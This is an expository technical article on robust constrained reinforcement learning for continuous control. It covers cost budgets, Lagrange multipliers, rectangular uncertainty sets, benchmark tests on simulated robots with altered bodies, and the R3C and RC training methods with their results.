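# Robust constrained reinforcement learning for continuous control when the dynamics differ from training

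## Safety limits, changed dynamics and how a constrained controller is trained

Robust constrained reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to do a task well while staying within a safety limit, even when the machine differs from the one it trained on. This last requirement is hard to meet. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, trained controllers to make a simulated two-legged walker walk while limiting how fast its joints move. On the standard walker, whose thigh measures 0.225 in the simulator's units, an ordinary constrained controller learned to keep its average cost for fast joint movement within the permitted 0.1. The same controller exceeded that limit on a walker that differed only in having a shorter thigh.

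### The constrained problem

At every time step the controller receives a *state*, a description of the machine, which for the walker is a list of 18 numbers. The controller responds with an *action*, here six numbers that drive the joints. The *dynamics* are the rule, possibly random, that determines the next state from the current state and action. In a simulator the dynamics are a physics program, and on a real robot they are the physical behaviour of the hardware and the floor. A *policy* is the controller's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a neural network. Each step also yields a *reward*, a number for progress on the task, and a *cost*, a number for unsafe behaviour.

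Training has to add these numbers up over time, and it normally gives later ones less weight. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward or cost that arrives *t* steps from now counts γ^*t* times its face value. Mankowitz and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so an event 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Write $J_r(\pi,p)$ for the expected discounted total of rewards when policy π runs under dynamics *p*, and $J_c(\pi,p)$ for the same total of costs:

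$$J_r(\pi,p)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi,p)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

A *constrained Markov decision process* is the problem of finding the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,p)\le B,$$

where *B* is the cost budget, which some papers call the threshold. Units need some care here. The formula limits a discounted total, whereas the walker's 0.1 is an average per step. With γ = 0.99, a steady average of 0.1 comes to a discounted total of about 10.

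A controller can meet a budget on expected cost and still reach unsafe states, because the budget limits only the average. Suppose each step on which a joint exceeds the speed limit costs 1 and every other step costs 0. An average budget of 0.1 per step then allows 100 violations in every episode of 1,000 steps. It also allows nine episodes with no violations and a tenth in which every step breaks the limit. Mankowitz and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which a system must satisfy once deployed, from soft constraints, where the aim is to have as few violations as possible. An expected-cost budget is closer to a soft constraint.

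Engineers who need a hard limit have other tools. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, point to control barrier functions, which are used to keep the machine out of states marked unsafe, and safety filters, which correct dangerous commands before the machine executes them. Both often need extra assumptions about the dynamics, so a changed leg can be a problem for them too. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, also point to shielding, which enforces a formal safety specification at run time, and to constraints on the tail of the cost distribution instead of its mean.

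### One actor, two critics

Most deep reinforcement learning for continuous control uses an *actor-critic* method. The actor is the policy network. A critic is a second network that estimates the total reward or cost that will follow a given action in a given state. Mankowitz and colleagues built on two such methods: D4PG, whose policy outputs a single action for each state, and DMPO, whose policy outputs a probability distribution over actions. A simplified training loop for a constrained controller is as follows.

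1. The policy picks an action, usually with a little random noise so that training also tries alternatives. The simulator returns a reward, a cost and the next state.
2. The program stores this transition (state, action, reward, cost, next state) in a memory called the replay buffer. The buffer for the walker held a million transitions.
3. The program draws a batch of stored transitions, 256 in these experiments, and computes two *Bellman targets* for each. A Bellman target is the immediate reward or cost plus γ times the critic's estimate at the next state.
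4. It adjusts the reward critic towards the reward targets and the cost critic towards the cost targets.
5. It adjusts the policy towards actions that the critics rate well, with high expected reward and not too much expected cost. Then the loop starts again.

In symbols, with $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ for the two critics and *s′* for the next state, the targets are

$$y_r=r+\gamma\,Q_r(s',\pi(s')),\qquad y_c=c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',\pi(s')).$$

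Suppose a step has a cost of 1 and the cost critic estimates the remaining cost from the next state as 11. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.89. If the critic had predicted 11.2 for the original state and action, the update raises that prediction towards 11.89. Over many thousands of such updates, the critic learns to predict higher costs for the earlier actions that led to a violation.

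Separate critics for reward and cost have become common, partly because the weight on cost changes during training. A single critic could estimate reward minus weighted cost directly, but it would have to relearn its estimates after each change. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the approach to several constraints, using one critic for the reward and one for each cost. Robust methods also use the separation because they treat reward and cost in opposite ways.

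### Setting the weight on cost

Step 5 leaves open how much expected cost is too much. The usual answer is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight λ ≥ 0 that turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi,p)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi,p)-B\big).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and correcting λ itself. When cost exceeds the budget, λ goes up, and when cost lies under the budget, λ comes down:

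$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-B)\big),$$

with η a step size. The floor at zero matters, because a negative weight would pay the policy for being unsafe; *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) imposes it through a projection step.

An invented example illustrates the rule. A walker has a budget of 10 for its discounted total cost and can use two gaits. The quick gait earns a reward of 60 at a cost of 12, and the careful gait earns 52 at a cost of 8.5. With λ = 2, the quick gait scores 60 − 24 = 36 and the careful one 52 − 17 = 35, so training favours the quick gait, which is 2 over budget. With η = 0.2, the multiplier then rises by 0.4 to 2.4. The scores become 31.2 and 31.6, so training favours the careful gait. That gait is 1.5 under budget, so the next update lowers λ to 2.1, and the quick gait again scores higher, by 34.8 to 34.15. A smaller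 η narrows this swing around the break-even weight of about 2.29, but it also makes the multiplier slower to react when the policy is unsafe.

Real training runs have the same trouble. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has roughly adapted to each new value before the multiplier changes again. In preliminary experiments for *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, frequent multiplier updates on old data, much of it from earlier versions of the policy, made the multipliers overcorrect and kept them from settling. Keeping the policy fixed until enough new data had been collected avoided this but took far more simulator steps.

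Constraint-rectified policy optimization, introduced in *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020), uses no multiplier. At each iteration, it estimates the expected cost and compares it with the budget plus a small tolerance. If the cost is within that bound, the next policy update is chosen only to improve reward. Otherwise, it is chosen only to reduce cost. In the example above, a policy with a cost of 12 would trigger a cost-reducing step at once, whereas a multiplier that started near zero might need many updates before it had any effect. A multiplier that has grown large also keeps suppressing reward for a while after the policy has become safe. Xu and colleagues found in their own experiments that the switching rule outperformed multiplier-based baselines. However, Ma and colleagues note that near the boundary the updates can flip back and forth, and the algorithm keeps no record of the best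 safe policy it has found.

### When the dynamics change

In plain constrained training, the critics and the multiplier both learn about cost only from the nominal environment, which is the unmodified simulator. *Model misspecification* is any difference between the simulator's dynamics and the dynamics in deployment. Such differences arise because parts wear, sensors drift out of calibration, and simulators only approximate physical robots.

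Mankowitz and colleagues tested whether the walker's failure was specific to one leg. They trained constrained D4PG controllers on ten tasks, froze the controllers, and then changed the simulated bodies (the walker, a four-legged robot and a cart balancing a pole) by increasing amounts. In many of the settings they tried, larger changes lowered the reward and pushed the constraint cost further above its limit.

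A small grid world from Ma and colleagues suggests the reason. An agent has to reach a target while avoiding certain squares. In training, every move goes where the agent intends, so a short path beside the dangerous squares is safe, and CRPO settles on it. In the test version the agent sometimes slips, which makes the short path dangerous. Training gave the agent no reason to prefer the longer path, because a safety margin only reduces reward in the nominal environment. Once the constraint holds there, ordinary constrained training favors giving up any remaining margin for more reward.

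Robust methods therefore bring other dynamics into training. The *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of dynamics against which the policy is meant to be safe. It can be a short list, such as walkers with thighs of 0.225, 0.20 and 0.17, or it can contain every rule within some distance of the nominal one. Designers usually choose it by hand from what they know about the machine, and nothing in the formula protects against a leg they left out. The robust constrained problem, which Queeney and colleagues credit to Mankowitz and colleagues and to a separate group led by Russel, is

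$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi,p)\le B.$$

The objective is to find the policy with the best worst-case reward among those whose expected cost stays within the budget under every dynamics in the set. Domain randomization instead optimizes the average over simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters. The minimum over reward and the maximum over cost are taken separately, so the dynamics that hurt reward most need not be the ones that raise cost most. A heavy leg might slow the walker down while a light one lets its joints spin too fast, and the policy must handle both. Individual violations remain possible, as before, because the budget limits only the expected cost, now under the worst dynamics.

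The multiplier rule carries over, with the worst-case cost estimate in place of the nominal one, although its claim to find the best safe policy weakens because, as *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) explains, the worst dynamics differ from policy to policy. In the critics only the next-state term of the Bellman target changes. With $V_r$ and $V_c$ for the critics' estimates at the next state,

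$$y_r=r+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V_r(s')\big],\qquad y_c=c+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V_c(s')\big].$$

The subscript on $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ reflects a strong assumption called *rectangularity*, which means that an imaginary opponent, usually called "nature", may choose different dynamics at every state and action, independently of its choices elsewhere. For the walker, the thigh could measure 0.17 on one step and 0.225 on the next. But a limb has a single length, which affects the dynamics at every state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that a parameter shared across states in this way breaks rectangularity, even in a weaker version where nature chooses separately for each state but jointly for all actions.

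Researchers accept the rectangularity assumption because it makes the worst case practical to compute. For a fixed policy, nature's choice of dynamics becomes an ordinary decision problem in which nature's "action" in each state is a choice of transition probabilities. Repeated Bellman updates solve this problem, with an error that shrinks by a factor of γ each round. Grand-Clément proves that without rectangularity, even deciding whether a given policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. His results are for problems with finitely many states and actions, so a neural-network controller can use the same form of update, but largely without the proof's guarantees.

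Rectangularity makes the worst case more pessimistic, as one of Grand-Clément's small examples shows. A single unknown probability governs the moves out of two states, and the agent starts in either with equal chance. The worst value of the probability is 1 for one state and 0 for the other. Since it cannot be both, the best policy guarantees an expected return of 0.25. If the probability can take a different value in each state, as rectangularity allows, the guarantee falls to 0. For costs the direction is reversed, so the rectangular worst case is at least as high as the cost under any one fixed leg in the set. A policy that stays within budget in that worst case also does so for each of those legs, provided the critics' estimates are right, but it may walk more cautiously than any of them requires.

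## How safety on unseen dynamics is tested

The theoretical guarantee mostly does not carry over to neural-network controllers, so researchers judge a controller's safety by running it under dynamics it did not train on. Several of the main comparisons use the same simulated robots, from the Real-World Reinforcement Learning suite, but they change different parts of the robots and score safety differently. A controller can therefore look safe in one test and unsafe in another.

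### The Real-World Reinforcement Learning suite

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presented the suite as an open-source benchmark. It extends the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots that run in the MuJoCo physics engine, with difficulties that engineers meet on real machines, such as delayed sensors, safety limits and bodies whose dimensions change. The benchmark grew out of four modified environments in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019). *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* (Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold) announced the release in August 2020, and a journal version of *An empirical investigation* followed in 2021.

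The suite has two tasks for each of four robots. Safety experiments have mostly used all but the humanoid. Cartpole is a cart on a track that has to swing up a hinged pole and balance it. The two-legged walker and the four-legged quadruped have to walk or run. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step earns a reward of at most 1, so a perfect return is 1,000.

| Robot | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the action | Available safety limits | Parameters a tester can change |
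|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 | 1 | cart position, cart acceleration, pole speed near balance | pole length, pole mass, joint damping, slider damping |
| Walker | 18 | 6 | joint angles, joint speeds, dangerous falls, upright torso | thigh length, torso length, joint damping, contact friction |
| Quadruped | 78 | 12 | joint angles, joint speeds, upright body, force on the feet | shin length, torso density, joint damping, contact friction |

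Each limit is a yes-or-no check at every step, but some limits apply only part of the time. For example, the limit on pole speed applies only while the pole is close to upright, so the controller may swing the pole at any speed on the way up. Violations therefore tend to cluster. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that a cartpole controller broke its limits more often while the cart was swinging back and forth. An average over the whole episode doesn't show this clustering.

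The *safety coefficient*, a setting between 0 and 1, determines how strict a check is and therefore what counts as a violation. At 1 the suite applies its basic limits. Lower values shrink the range of behaviour that counts as safe, and at 0 the task is probably impossible. An experimenter has to choose both this coefficient and the cost budget, which limits how many violations a policy may commit.

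Mankowitz and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.3 and chose budgets that left room for a policy to do the task safely. The budget for the quadruped's joint angles was an average cost of 0.7 per step, compared with 0.1 for the walker's joint speeds. If each violation costs 1, as the yes-or-no checks suggest, a quadruped could exceed its joint-angle limit on 700 of 1,000 steps and still count as safe.

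Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, kept the same budget for all five tasks, a total cost of 100 per episode, and tuned the coefficient instead. For each task they tried values from 0.15 to 0.30 and chose the lowest at which a constrained controller still earned as much reward as an unconstrained one. For the two running tasks, they chose the value that left the smallest gap. The chosen value was 0.15 for the walking quadruped and 0.25 for the walking walker. The constraint therefore reduced reward little or not at all in the nominal environment, which is a fairly easy starting point. On cartpole, the two groups used different limits (pole speed in one case, cart position in the other), so percentages from the two papers are hardly comparable.

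Dulac-Arnold and colleagues defined four levels of difficulty for each robot, with changes to its physical parameters that range from small to very large. The walker's thigh length is normally 0.225, and it varies from 0.225 to 0.25 at the easiest level and from 0.1 to 0.7 at the hardest. At the hardest level for the quadruped, the shins are up to eight times their normal length. The suite can also vary a parameter between episodes. For instance, the parameter can drift upwards and then jump back, like a part that wears out and is replaced. Safety tests in this field generally hold each altered value fixed, so they cover constant differences from training better than gradual wear.

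### A frozen controller on changed bodies

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran an early version of the test without a safety limit. They trained a D4PG controller on each normal robot until its performance settled, then varied the supported parameters. In many cases the controller failed completely. This showed that altered dynamics can ruin a task, but a robot can walk badly without breaking a safety limit. For example, a walker that has collapsed and lies still would stay within a limit on joint speed.

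When Mankowitz and colleagues tested ten frozen constrained controllers on robots with changed bodies, return fell and excess cost rose as the bodies changed. All ten had kept their expected cost within the limit on the nominal robot, and none learned anything after that, so the new dynamics must account for the difference. The controllers were not trading safety for return, since both got worse.

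The test shows that the problem exists, but not how much of it training could prevent. All ten controllers were trained with the same learning algorithm, and no robust controller was tested for comparison. Some of the altered bodies may be so awkward that no policy could make them walk while staying within the limit, in which case even a perfect training method would not prevent violations.

### Three kinds of held-out test

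Researchers compare training methods by running the trained controllers on *held-out dynamics*, which were not used in training. What they can learn depends on where the held-out dynamics lie relative to the training dynamics.

Suppose a walker is trained with thighs of 0.225, 0.20 and 0.17, then tested with a thigh of 0.19. The worst-case bound does not cover this test, even if the policy is safe at both 0.20 and 0.17. It does cover random mixtures of the training values, so if a coin toss at every step chose between the 0.20 and 0.17 thighs, the expected cost could not exceed the worst case over the three values. But a 0.19 thigh takes the walker to a different next state, probably somewhere between the states the other two would produce, and the future cost from there could be higher than from either. A much higher cost seems unlikely if the physics is smooth and the training values are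 closely spaced. Testing between the training values checks whether a handful of simulators is enough to represent the whole range.

A thigh of 0.148 is shorter than anything in training. Testing at this length measures how much margin is left when the designer correctly guessed which part would change but underestimated the change. The result depends heavily on how far the test value lies beyond the training values, because any controller will fail if the leg is extreme enough. An average over such tests therefore means little unless the distances are reported with it. Mankowitz and colleagues used 55 held-out values across six tasks. Of these, 39 lie beyond the training values and 16 lie between them, so the overall averages mostly measure extrapolation. For the quadruped's shin and the walker's torso, all the held-out values lie beyond the training values.

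The designer may also randomize the wrong parameter during training. Queeney and Benosman tested this case by using domain randomization to train one set of walkers on floors with friction from 0.40 to 1.00, then testing them with torso lengths from 0.10 to 0.50. Only the nominal walker appeared in both training and testing. A policy that stays safe in this test has learned some general caution, because adapting to slippery floors doesn't help when the torso is longer. For comparison, they trained a second set on torso lengths from 0.20 to 0.40. These walkers were much safer in the test, but it was only partly held out for them because their training range covered the middle half of the test range.

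The same test can thus be easy for one method and hard for another. Plain constrained training uses a single body, so every altered body is new to the policy. Other methods also train on one body but perturb the recorded next states instead of the limbs. Their uncertainty set is not defined by torso length, so it is hard to tell whether a torso of 0.45 falls inside it. Queeney and colleagues, whose method is of this type, note that each algorithm is trained to be safe only in a specific set of environments, and they do not expect the policies to remain safe in every test. When such a policy fails, the training may have gone wrong or the body may lie outside the set.

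All these tests change one parameter at a time, but a real robot is likely to differ from its simulator in several ways at once. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined mild versions of many difficulties, including an altered body, delays, noise and faulty sensors. Each difficulty alone had left the learner close to its best performance. Under all of them together, the average return of a D4PG walker fell from 983 to 514, and that of a cartpole controller from 860 to 482. These controllers had trained under the combined conditions and had no safety budget, so the figures measure only reward. Still, a controller that stays safe when one parameter changes may not stay safe when several change together.

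### Four ways to score the same controller

Mankowitz and colleagues score a controller by its *overshoot*, the amount by which its cost exceeds the budget, counted as zero when it does not. Write $\bar c$ for the average cost per step and *b* for the budget per step. They combine overshoot with the return *R*, the sum of rewards over an episode, into a *penalized return*:

$$\text{overshoot}=\max(0,\;\bar c-b),\qquad R_{\text{penalized}}=R-1000\times\text{overshoot}.$$

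The weight of 1,000 cancels the division by the length of the episode. One extra violation in 1,000 steps raises the overshoot by 0.001 and takes one point off the return, which equals the maximum reward for a single step. A controller can therefore make up for violations by walking better.

Queeney and Benosman instead report a *safe rate*, the share of policy and test-environment pairs in which the cost stays within the budget. For each task, they trained five policies from different random starting points and ran each one for ten episodes in every test environment. A safe rate of 80 per cent could mean that four of the five policies are safe in every environment, or that every policy exceeds the budget in a fifth of them.

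Their other safety measure is *normalized cost*. They divide a method's cost by the average cost of plain constrained training in the same task and test environment, then average these ratios, so 0.5 means half the cost of plain training. This calculation doesn't use the budget. If plain training costs 10 in one environment and 400 in another, and a new method costs 20 and 200, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, which makes the new method look worse. But if the budget is 100, the increase from 10 to 20 stays within it, and the new method reduces the only violation from 300 over budget to 100 over.

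An invented example with two policies and three test environments shows how the measures conflict. The cost budget is 100 per 1,000-step episode, both policies earn a return of 800 in every environment, and plain constrained training incurs costs of 100, 200 and 400 in the three environments. Overshoot is measured in total cost per episode.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in each environment | 90, 95, 300 | 105, 110, 110 |
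| Safe rate | 67% | 0% |
| Mean overshoot | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| Mean penalized return | 733.3 | 791.7 |
| Normalized cost | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Policy A stays within the cost budget of 100 in two of three environments and policy B in none, so A has the higher safe rate. B does better on the other measures because it never exceeds the budget by more than 10, while A exceeds it by 200 in the third environment. If the limit protects the joints from gradual wear, B is clearly the better controller. If the machine shuts down whenever its cost exceeds the budget, A is better because it still works in two environments.

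Two of B's three wins are also fragile. If A earned 60 points more return than B in every environment, it would score slightly higher on penalized return with the same violations. If the costs under plain training had been 50, 100 and 600, the normalized costs would be 1.08 for A and 1.13 for B, reversing their order. The safe rate is sensitive to estimation error when costs are near the budget. B's cost of 105 in the first environment is estimated from a few episodes, and ten more might lower the estimate to 98, which would raise B's safe rate from 0 to 33 per cent but barely change its overshoot.

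None of the four measures shows the highest cost across the test environments, which is what worst-case training is meant to limit. In the example, that cost is 300 for A and 110 for B. Queeney and Benosman plot the cost separately for each altered body, so a reader can find the highest value there. All of these figures need to be read alongside reward, because a walker that falls and stays down will keep within the joint-speed limit.

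Small differences between methods also need care. Queeney and colleagues reused the five tasks and the scoring of Queeney and Benosman and added paired t-tests, which test the differences between matched results instead of comparing two overall averages. Pairing helps because some environments are hard for every method, and that shared difficulty would otherwise make differences between methods harder to detect. But each method still has only five policies per task, and the same five are tested at every torso length. Forty results from five policies are weaker evidence than forty from separately trained policies, and a gap of a few percentage points in the safe rate could come from one policy that trained badly.

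## Training against the worst of a few simulators

After showing that ordinary constrained controllers violate their constraints when the robot's body is altered, Mankowitz and colleagues proposed a training method to reduce these violations. It uses a few simulators, each containing a slightly different robot, and the critics learn from whichever simulator leads to the worst next state. The designer only has to supply a short list of bodies, without specifying how likely each one is.

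The 2020 method builds on earlier work that had no safety limit. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) modified MPO, the algorithm from which DMPO derives, so that its critic's target used the lowest value among the next states produced by three simulators. On altered bodies not used in training, the robust controllers earned more reward than ordinary ones in all nine tasks. The 2020 method extends this use of the worst case to cost.

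### Two robust objectives

Mankowitz and colleagues defined two versions of the problem. R3C, short for "robust return, robust constraint", is the full robust constrained problem, with the worst case taken for both reward and cost. RC, "robust constraint", takes it for cost alone. With $p_0$ for the dynamics of the nominal environment, RC is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi,p_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p'\in\mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi,p')\le B.$$

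RC and R3C use the same constraint, so they allow the same policies. Among these, RC selects the policy with the highest reward on the standard robot, while R3C selects the policy whose lowest reward across the different robot bodies is highest. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest RC for machines where a change in dynamics threatens safety much more than reward.

### One training step

The controller itself only ever acts in the nominal simulator. The other bodies enter through the data that the critics learn from:

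1. The controller observes state *s* in the nominal simulator and picks action *a*. The simulator returns a reward and a cost.
2. The program also runs each altered simulator for one step from the same state *s* with the same action *a*. For example, a walker with a thigh of 0.17 starts with the joint angles and speeds of the standard walker but ends the step in a slightly different state.
3. The program stores one transition that contains all the next states, and the episode continues from the nominal one.
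4. When the program later draws this transition from the replay buffer, the two critics estimate the future return and the future cost at every stored next state.
5. For the targets, plain constrained training uses both nominal estimates. RC uses the nominal return and the highest cost. R3C uses the lowest return and the highest cost.

The policy then moves towards actions with a high combined value, which is the return estimate minus the Lagrange multiplier times the cost estimate.

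Suppose a step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, the discount factor is 0.99 and the multiplier is 2. Three simulators, the nominal one first, each produce a next state. The return critic's estimates at these states are 50, 46 and 38, and the cost critic's are 3, 8 and 5.

| Training | Return estimate used | Cost estimate used | Return target | Cost target | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
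| Plain | 50 (nominal) | 3 (nominal) | 50.50 | 2.97 | 44.56 |
| RC | 50 (nominal) | 8 (second simulator) | 50.50 | 7.92 | 34.66 |
| R3C | 38 (third simulator) | 8 (second simulator) | 38.62 | 7.92 | 22.78 |

R3C uses the worst return, which comes from the third simulator, and the worst cost, which comes from the second. The return target is 1 + 0.99 × 38 = 38.62 and the cost target is 0 + 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, so the combined value is 38.62 − 2 × 7.92 = 22.78.

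The training method can change which action the policy chooses. Suppose a gentler action also has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, with return estimates of 44, 43 and 41 and cost estimates of 3, 4 and 4. Its combined values are 38.62 under plain training, 36.64 under RC and 33.67 under R3C. The first action therefore scores higher under plain training, by 44.56 to 38.62, but the gentler one scores higher under both robust versions. The first action is better on the standard robot, but its results vary much more between bodies.

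The multiplier also responds to the worst case. If the expected total costs from the start of an episode were 3, 8 and 5, and the budget were 6, plain training would lower the multiplier and the robust versions would raise it.

In the experiments, each critic predicts a probability distribution over 51 possible totals between −150 and 150, rather than a single number. Training reduces the distance between the predicted distribution and the target distribution. The rule for combining the simulators is the same.

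Running the altered simulators for only one step limits the computation to three simulator steps for every step of experience, but it also limits what the critics can learn. In principle one step is enough, because the estimate at the altered next state was trained on worst-case targets and so already accounts for worst-case dynamics at later steps. But after 50 steps, a walker that really had short thighs would reach postures that the standard walker seldom takes. The replay buffer would hold few transitions that start from those postures, apart from those supplied by random exploration and the clumsy early stages of training. The critics would therefore have to extrapolate, and nothing in the update checks whether they do so correctly.

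### One worst simulator or two

R3C's combined value in the example is 22.78, which is lower than the value in any single simulator (44.56 in the nominal simulator, 30.70 in the second and 28.72 in the third). It is lower because R3C pairs the third simulator's return with the second simulator's cost. This is too pessimistic as a forecast for any one robot, but it matches the objective, which takes the worst return and the worst cost separately. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) also notes that the two worst cases differ.

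Mankowitz and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 20 October 2020. In the same month, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) also proposed robust constrained Markov decision processes, in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*. They too wrote the problem with separate worst cases for performance and cost, but their algorithm uses one worst-case model for both. It learns from whole simulated trajectories, in which each step can lead to only one next state, and they argue that reward and cost are coupled in reality because both arise along the same path. The designer decides whether the model should be the worst for performance or the worst for cost.

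In the worked example, the third simulator is the worst for performance, with a combined value of 28.72 and a cost estimate of 5. With a budget of 6, the multiplier would fall even though the second simulator's cost is 8. Choosing the worst simulator for cost avoids this problem, but training then leaves out the simulator in which the robot performs worst.

The two groups also define the uncertainty set differently. Russel and colleagues assume a finite number of states and include every set of transition probabilities close to the probabilities estimated from data. They measure closeness by the *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. For a state and action observed *n* times, the permitted distance is

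$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{S\,A\,2^{S}}{\delta}},$$

where *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions and δ is a confidence parameter. Their experiments used *n* = 100 and δ = 0.9. With 10 states and 10 actions, ψ is about 0.48, so nature can shift up to 0.24 of the probability from good next states to bad ones. With 300 states, ψ exceeds 2, the largest L1 distance possible, and the set then contains every conceivable rule for the next state. A walker whose state is a list of 18 continuous numbers is far outside the range of this formula. A list of simulated bodies avoids the difficulty because it contains only changes that the physics engine can produce.

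The evidence for the method is also thin. Russel and colleagues presented it at a NeurIPS workshop and tested it on one problem, in which a shop orders stock to meet random demand. They compared an ordinary policy, a robust policy without a constraint and a robust constrained policy. The ordinary policy had a slightly higher expected return than the robust ones, and the robust constrained policy did better than the robust unconstrained one. But they did not report constraint violations or include a constrained policy without robustness, so the test doesn't show whether robustness made the constraint hold more often.

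A follow-up, *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021), turns the algorithm into an actor-critic method but still draws each next state from the worst-case probabilities, so its agent visits the bad states, unlike R3C's. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, points out that facing the worst case from the first episode may be too hard for an untrained policy, and that if the critic wrongly assigns one state a very poor value, the simulation will send the agent there far too often, whatever state it is in and whatever action it takes.

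Bossens proposes a compromise in which an opponent starts from the nominal dynamics and gradually learns to make them worse. The opponent minimizes the combined value, so there is again a single worst case, but one that reflects both reward and cost. In the example, it would choose the third simulator while the multiplier is below about 2.67 and the second once it is higher. At a multiplier of 2, the agent would learn from a cost estimate of 5 instead of 8. It would seem to be within a budget of 6 at first, and the opponent would switch to the second simulator only if something else raised the multiplier. The gradual opponent gave the best overall performance in Bossens's own tests, which covered stock management and a navigation task but not robots with changed limbs.

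Bossens also points out that R3C is limited mainly because it can handle only a few simulators, so its uncertainty set covers a narrow range of dynamics, and because the designer has to know which of the simulator's internal parameters to vary. Three values of thigh length are easy to run, but three values each of thigh length, torso length, joint damping and floor friction make 81 combinations, so every step of experience would need 81 simulator steps.

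### Six tasks and their altered bodies

Mankowitz and colleagues tested the method on six tasks and trained each controller from five random starting points. In each task they varied one physical parameter of the robot. The robust controllers trained on only three values of it, the normal one and two altered ones. The tests used nine further values per task, or ten for the quadruped.

The last column of the table gives the distance from the most extreme test value to the nearest training value, divided by the width of the training range. A value of 1 means that the most extreme test value lies outside the training range by the full width of that range.

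| Robot and parameter | Budget per step | Training values | Held-out values | Farthest test beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, joint damping | 0.115 | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.035 | 2.5 |
| Cartpole, slider damping | 0.115 | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Cartpole, pole mass | 0.115 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Quadruped, shin length | 0.7 | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.2 | 1.1 |
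| Walker, thigh length | 0.1 | 0.225, 0.20, 0.17 | 0.148 to 0.21 | 0.4 |
| Walker, torso length | 0.1 | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 5.75 |

The walker's torso is the extreme case. The longest training torso is 13 per cent longer than normal, and the test torsos are 40 to 90 per cent longer. Even the shortest test torso exceeds the longest training torso by twice the width of the training range. The thigh tests are much milder, and four of the nine fall between training values.

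The choice of training simulators matters a good deal, as the 2019 experiments without a cost budget showed. On a task where a pendulum has to swing up, Mankowitz and colleagues first trained with parameter values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and tested at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. The robust controllers did better when 1.2 was replaced with 1.3 and then with 1.4. On a pole-balancing task tested at pole lengths of 2.0 to 2.3 metres, robust controllers did nearly as well as possible when the third training length was close to the test lengths, but performance dropped when it was 3.5 metres. Including an unrealistic simulator can therefore make the controller worse on the realistic ones. The number of simulators seemed less important, since larger training sets gave similar results, and the researchers settled on three to save computation.

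### Less overshoot and more reward

The 2020 comparison included plain constrained training and four robust versions. One, labelled R below, used the worst case for return only. The others were RC, R3C and SR3C. SR3C is a soft-robust version that Mankowitz and colleagues ran only with D4PG. The results are averages over all held-out bodies in all six tasks.

| Base algorithm | Training | Return | Penalized return | Overshoot |
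|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG | Plain constrained | 673 | 491 | 0.18 ± 0.053 |
| D4PG | R | 708 | 542 | 0.17 ± 0.046 |
| D4PG | RC | 684 | 579 | 0.11 ± 0.050 |
| D4PG | SR3C | 723 | 601 | 0.12 ± 0.038 |
| D4PG | R3C | 734 | 635 | 0.10 ± 0.049 |
| DMPO | Plain constrained | 599 | 411 | 0.19 ± 0.049 |
| DMPO | R | 686 | 500 | 0.19 ± 0.036 |
| DMPO | RC | 674 | 556 | 0.12 ± 0.036 |
| DMPO | R3C | 752 | 653 | 0.10 ± 0.040 |

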